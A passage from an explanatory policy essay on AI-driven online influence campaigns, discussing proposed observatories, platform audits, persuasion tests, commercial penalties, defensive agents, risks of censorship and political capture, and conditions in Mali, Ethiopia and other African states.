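In all three places, someone first has to find the operator. A fine means little to an anonymous group abroad with no local office or assets, and another government may refuse to help. The law has a better chance against commercial operators closer to home, which have an address and clients to lose. Anthropic traced one network of about 70 fake news sites to an advertising agency in France, which rewrote the same stories in opposite political directions for different audiences.

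Company rules cover more than any of these laws. A developer that recognised the operation could close the account without proving harm, a foreign sponsor or an intention to influence a vote. A platform could do the same under its terms of service. But both would be making a private judgement about lawful speech, and neither could stop the operator from switching to an open-weight model and new accounts.

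### A shared observatory and independent audits

In *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues propose institutions to fill some of these gaps. Their "AI Influence Observatory" would be a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies that agree on standards of evidence and share what they find. It would combine limited, privacy-protecting platform data with journalism and reports from whistleblowers. An impartial international body would investigate severe cross-border cases and publish verified reports. National regulators could use the observatory's reports to justify fines or sanctions, but the observatory itself would not punish anyone.

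Sharing information helps because each investigator sees only part of a campaign. OpenAI was able to connect its banned operator to the later case because Anthropic had published the details. For the 200 personas, combining a developer's records with a platform's account data might identify an operator whom neither company could identify alone.

But without good data, the observatory would mostly have to rely on what companies choose to publish. EU law already entitles researchers to some platform data, and in December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. The observatory would probably need similar legal backing, at least to get data from the platforms with the most to hide.

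The *Science* article also calls for platforms to run detectors continuously and for public audits of how platforms use them. Platforms have reasons to search for fake accounts less thoroughly than they could. These accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and users who can't recognise them can't leave in protest. Audited figures would at least show advertisers how much of the traffic they pay for comes from bots.

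An audit needs a standard, but detectors that do well on one campaign often do badly on the next. Auditors could check whether a platform tests its detectors on fresh cases, how many innocent accounts it flags and how quickly it deals with appeals, but they could not certify that it is free of hidden personas. Some of the checking would have to stay confidential, because publishing the methods in full would help operators adapt.

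The same article suggests that leading AI laboratories should submit their models to standardised tests of persuasion. Anthropic's campaign tests come close, but the company designs and changes them and reports the results itself. With a common test run by outsiders, people could compare companies and tell whether a new model is safer than the last.

### Commercial penalties and defensive agents

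Schroeder and colleagues propose removing non-compliant platforms from app stores or advertising markets. They want platforms to pay nothing for content spread by malicious swarms and to ignore artificial engagement when sharing revenue. They also target the trade in manipulation, in which private firms sell anything from fake likes to complete influence campaigns.

Cutting off the money for fake engagement seems the most practical of these ideas. It would deter people who run personas for profit, and an honest user penalised by mistake would lose some income but could still post. It would do little against a state that is willing to lose money. Removing a platform from an app store is much more severe, because it would punish millions of ordinary users for the platform's failings. It would also give a few companies, or whoever instructs them, power over which platforms people can easily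 use.

The proposal for openly labelled defensive agents, which would answer manipulation with warnings and accurate information, raises the same worry more strongly. The article explains that these agents would be at a disadvantage against malicious swarms, because outrage and fear tend to spread further than careful messages, and honest agents may not impersonate people or exploit their emotions. Too many defensive posts could also crowd out the human discussion they were meant to protect.

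The proposal would therefore allow such agents only with independent oversight, public criteria for what counts as a manipulative campaign, and unmistakable labels. Under it, agents should intervene only where someone has detected and verified manipulation, but they could also prepare communities in advance for emerging threats. These two positions are hard to reconcile, because a verification requirement does little to restrain officials who may send out agents against a campaign that has not yet happened.

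### Censorship, capture and domestic elites

Critics could object that these safeguards give governments new ways to suppress speech. The reply in *Science* is that monitors should judge where posts come from and whether accounts are coordinated, not whether the content is true. This limit is sensible because it would stop officials from removing a view simply by calling it false, but they could still present the coordination behind a real protest as evidence of manipulation.

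Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge the danger of political capture. They say poorly designed rules could let governments punish selected platforms and could discourage alternatives such as decentralised networks, so they prefer commercial pressure. I think this answer is incomplete, because somebody still has to decide which platforms have failed to comply, and a captured regulator could misuse an app-store ban as easily as a fine. Spreading the decisions among an independent observatory, auditors and courts would offer more protection.

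The hardest objection is that domestic politicians, who write the rules, are often among the most prolific sources of manipulation. The authors acknowledge this and insist that safeguards cover parties, campaigns, officeholders, and party-linked media and contractors. They also suggest targeting the commercial market for manipulation because direct regulation faces so much resistance. But passing a law against that market would also require votes from politicians who are its customers. Anthropic reports that the seller of an election-manipulation platform in Malaysia sought a contract with the country's communications regulator, but Anthropic found no evidence that the seller got one.

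### Proposals for conflict-affected African states

These objections are most pressing where governments already restrict the press or organise online propaganda. In October, Schroeder and colleagues considered what safeguards might work in African countries, using Mali and Ethiopia as their main cases. They describe Mali's public debate as fragmented, with armed groups, foreign powers and citizen journalists competing and few institutions able to check claims. Ethiopia's government is better organised, and research they cite describes a state "media army" of paid activists and influencers. An independent monitor might help journalists in Mali work out who is speaking, but a state-controlled monitor in Ethiopia could become part of the government's propaganda.

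AI models perform worse in many African languages than in English because less data is available, and this may limit what fully automated personas can do in those languages. But the same shortage weakens moderation, fact-checking and the detection of coordinated accounts. An operator can hire local speakers to correct the model's mistakes, while a platform may have nobody who understands the posts. The October article therefore calls for platforms to adopt detection standards suited to the region, submit to transparent audits and give independent researchers access to data. It also recommends evaluating detectors separately for each language and dialect, with local speakers judging idioms and coded expressions.

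One proposal is for the African Union and two regional blocs, ECOWAS in West Africa and IGAD in East Africa, to monitor AI-enabled influence together. These bodies already do work such as election observation and peace mediation. Early-warning networks would look for influence campaigns before elections, ceasefire talks and constitutional changes, when a false appearance of public support could do the most damage.

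Regional monitoring could help a country that lacks its own specialists, but the members of regional bodies are governments, including some that run campaigns themselves. ECOWAS also has little authority in Mali, one of the article's two main countries of concern, because Mali left the bloc in January 2025. The article calls for the monitoring networks to include groups outside government and to protect political speech, which would matter more here than the choice of regional body.

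Uganda's 2021 election shows how enforcement can backfire. Facebook suspended government-linked accounts for coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The government then blocked Facebook, and ordinary Ugandans lost a place to discuss the election. Identity checks also risk harming ordinary users. The October article cites Egyptian activists who used accounts without personal details to avoid repression, and recommends strong legal protection against unmasking people like them.

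The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 36% of people in its Africa region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide, and radio was the most widely used source of news in a survey of 38 African countries. Low internet use limits how many people AI personas can reach directly. But journalists and officials who are online may repeat what they see there, and people who hear a claim on the radio will not see any label or correction attached to the original post. One recommendation is therefore to support community radio, local fact-checkers and verification material in local languages. This would also help counter rumours that real people start.
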